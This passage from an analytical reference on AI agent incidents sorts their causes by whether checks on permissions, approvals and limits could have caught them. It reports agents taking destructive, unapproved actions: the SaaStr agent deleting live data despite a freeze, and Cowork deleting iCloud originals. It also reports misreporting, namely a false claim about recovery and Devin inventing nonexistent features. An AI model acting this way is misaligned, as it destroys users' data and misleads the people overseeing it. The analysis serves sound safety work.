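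But a checkpoint before every deletion would have given Yue more than 200 prompts, and people read prompts less carefully as they accumulate. A single prompt listing all the emails would have been closer to what she asked for.

### A day spent on an impossible task

Answer.AI, a research lab, spent a month testing Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. For one task, the lab asked Devin to put several applications into a single Railway deployment, which Railway doesn't support. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that Devin worked on this for over a day and invented features that Railway doesn't have.

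Chen and colleagues cite this as a loop without a halting condition. They could be right, but Answer.AI was a customer and could see only that Devin kept going, which would have looked the same if Devin had a three-day limit. Cognition could have checked the code for an effective limit on time or cost, but Answer.AI couldn't because the code isn't public.

A two-hour limit would have saved most of the day, but the task would still have failed, and the limit might have cut off other tasks that Devin could have finished. An analyzer also couldn't have recognized that the task was impossible, because the task didn't exist until Answer.AI typed it in.

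### What a check could see

These judgments depend on the accuracy of the incident reports, and some reports blame agents for what people did. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources, corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of the two, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error. Anyone who relied on the headline would have wrongly looked for the cause in the agent's permissions.

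The faults in the other five incidents fall into three groups:

| Incident | Visible in the scaffolding | Visible only with the wider environment | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | The agent's access to the live database, and a freeze that no code enforced | Nothing reported | The decision to run destructive commands, and the false claim about recovery |
| PocketOS | Possibly a setting that let commands run without approval | The stray token, the immediate deletion, and backups that disappeared with the volume | The misread problem, and the guess that only staging was affected |
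| DataTalks.Club | Skipped permission prompts, one state file for everything, and no deletion protection | Backups that AWS deleted with the database | The replaced state file, and Grigorev's mistaken consent |
| OpenClaw | No enforced approval before deletion | An inbox large enough to trigger compaction | The forgotten instruction |
| Devin | A missing or generous limit, if there was one | Railway's lack of support for the request | The failure to recognize an impossible task |

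Three of the five incidents had a clear fault in the scaffolding, and fixing it would probably have prevented most of the damage. In SaaStr's case, only the vendor was well placed to find the fault. At PocketOS, the known faults were all outside the agent, so an analyzer limited to the agent's code could have found nothing wrong. As far as the accounts show, no incident involved a dead end, a deadlock or colliding writes. Checks of permissions, approvals and limits would have been useful, as would an ordinary inspection of cloud settings.

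Every incident also has an entry in the last column, usually a bad decision by the model. The checks are still useful because an agent's access limits how much damage a bad decision can do. If SaaStr's agent had been working on a separate database, the decision that deleted the company's live records would have deleted only test data.

Other incidents belong almost entirely in the last column. Wang and colleagues describe one in which Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, copied files that were only placeholders for documents stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. An agent that organizes files needs permission to copy and delete them, so a permission check would have found nothing unusual. An approval step might not have helped either, because the user could have checked the empty copies without noticing a problem. In the replication, Codex and Claude Code both made this mistake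 in all three of their sessions, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did not.

Faults are much easier to identify after they have caused harm. An analyzer that warned about every agent with access to live data would have flagged SaaStr's app, but it would also have flagged many setups that never lose anything, and nobody has measured how many. The accounts may also overrepresent visible faults. Crane blames his suppliers, and Railway uses its reply to promote its own tools for agents. A victim who finds a fault to repair also has more to write about than one whose agent made a bad choice.

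### The same sorting for ROGUE-AI's causes

The same sorting can be done roughly for a larger set, ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents with harm in the wild. Wang and colleagues labeled the causes, but the grouping is a judgment made for this reference.

| Cause | Incidents | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked authority | 21 (29%) | Visible in the scaffolding | The code shows whether there is a confirmation or limit. |
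| Wrong target | 23 (32%) | Visible only with the wider environment | The code doesn't show which target the model will choose, but an inventory of systems and credentials shows which ones it can reach. |
| Goal overreach and instruction disregard | 17 (24%) | Not visible | The model goes beyond its task or breaks a rule. |
| All other causes | 11 (15%) | Not sorted | These causes are too varied for one group. |

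By this count, a check could have found a relevant fault in between 29% and 61% of the incidents, depending on how much of the environment it covered. The range is rough because the labels can leave out faults in the setup. For example, Wang and colleagues label the DataTalks.Club deletion as a wrong target, although Grigorev could have found three faults in his own files and settings. They also give a broken code freeze as an example of instruction disregard, but Replit could have seen that its agent had access to live data.

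The labels can also make a fault seem easier to find than it was. A confirmation may be missing from another company's service, as it was from Railway's API, where the agent's developer can't add it. Some of the wrong-target incidents probably resemble the iCloud deletion, in which the agent had only the access it needed.
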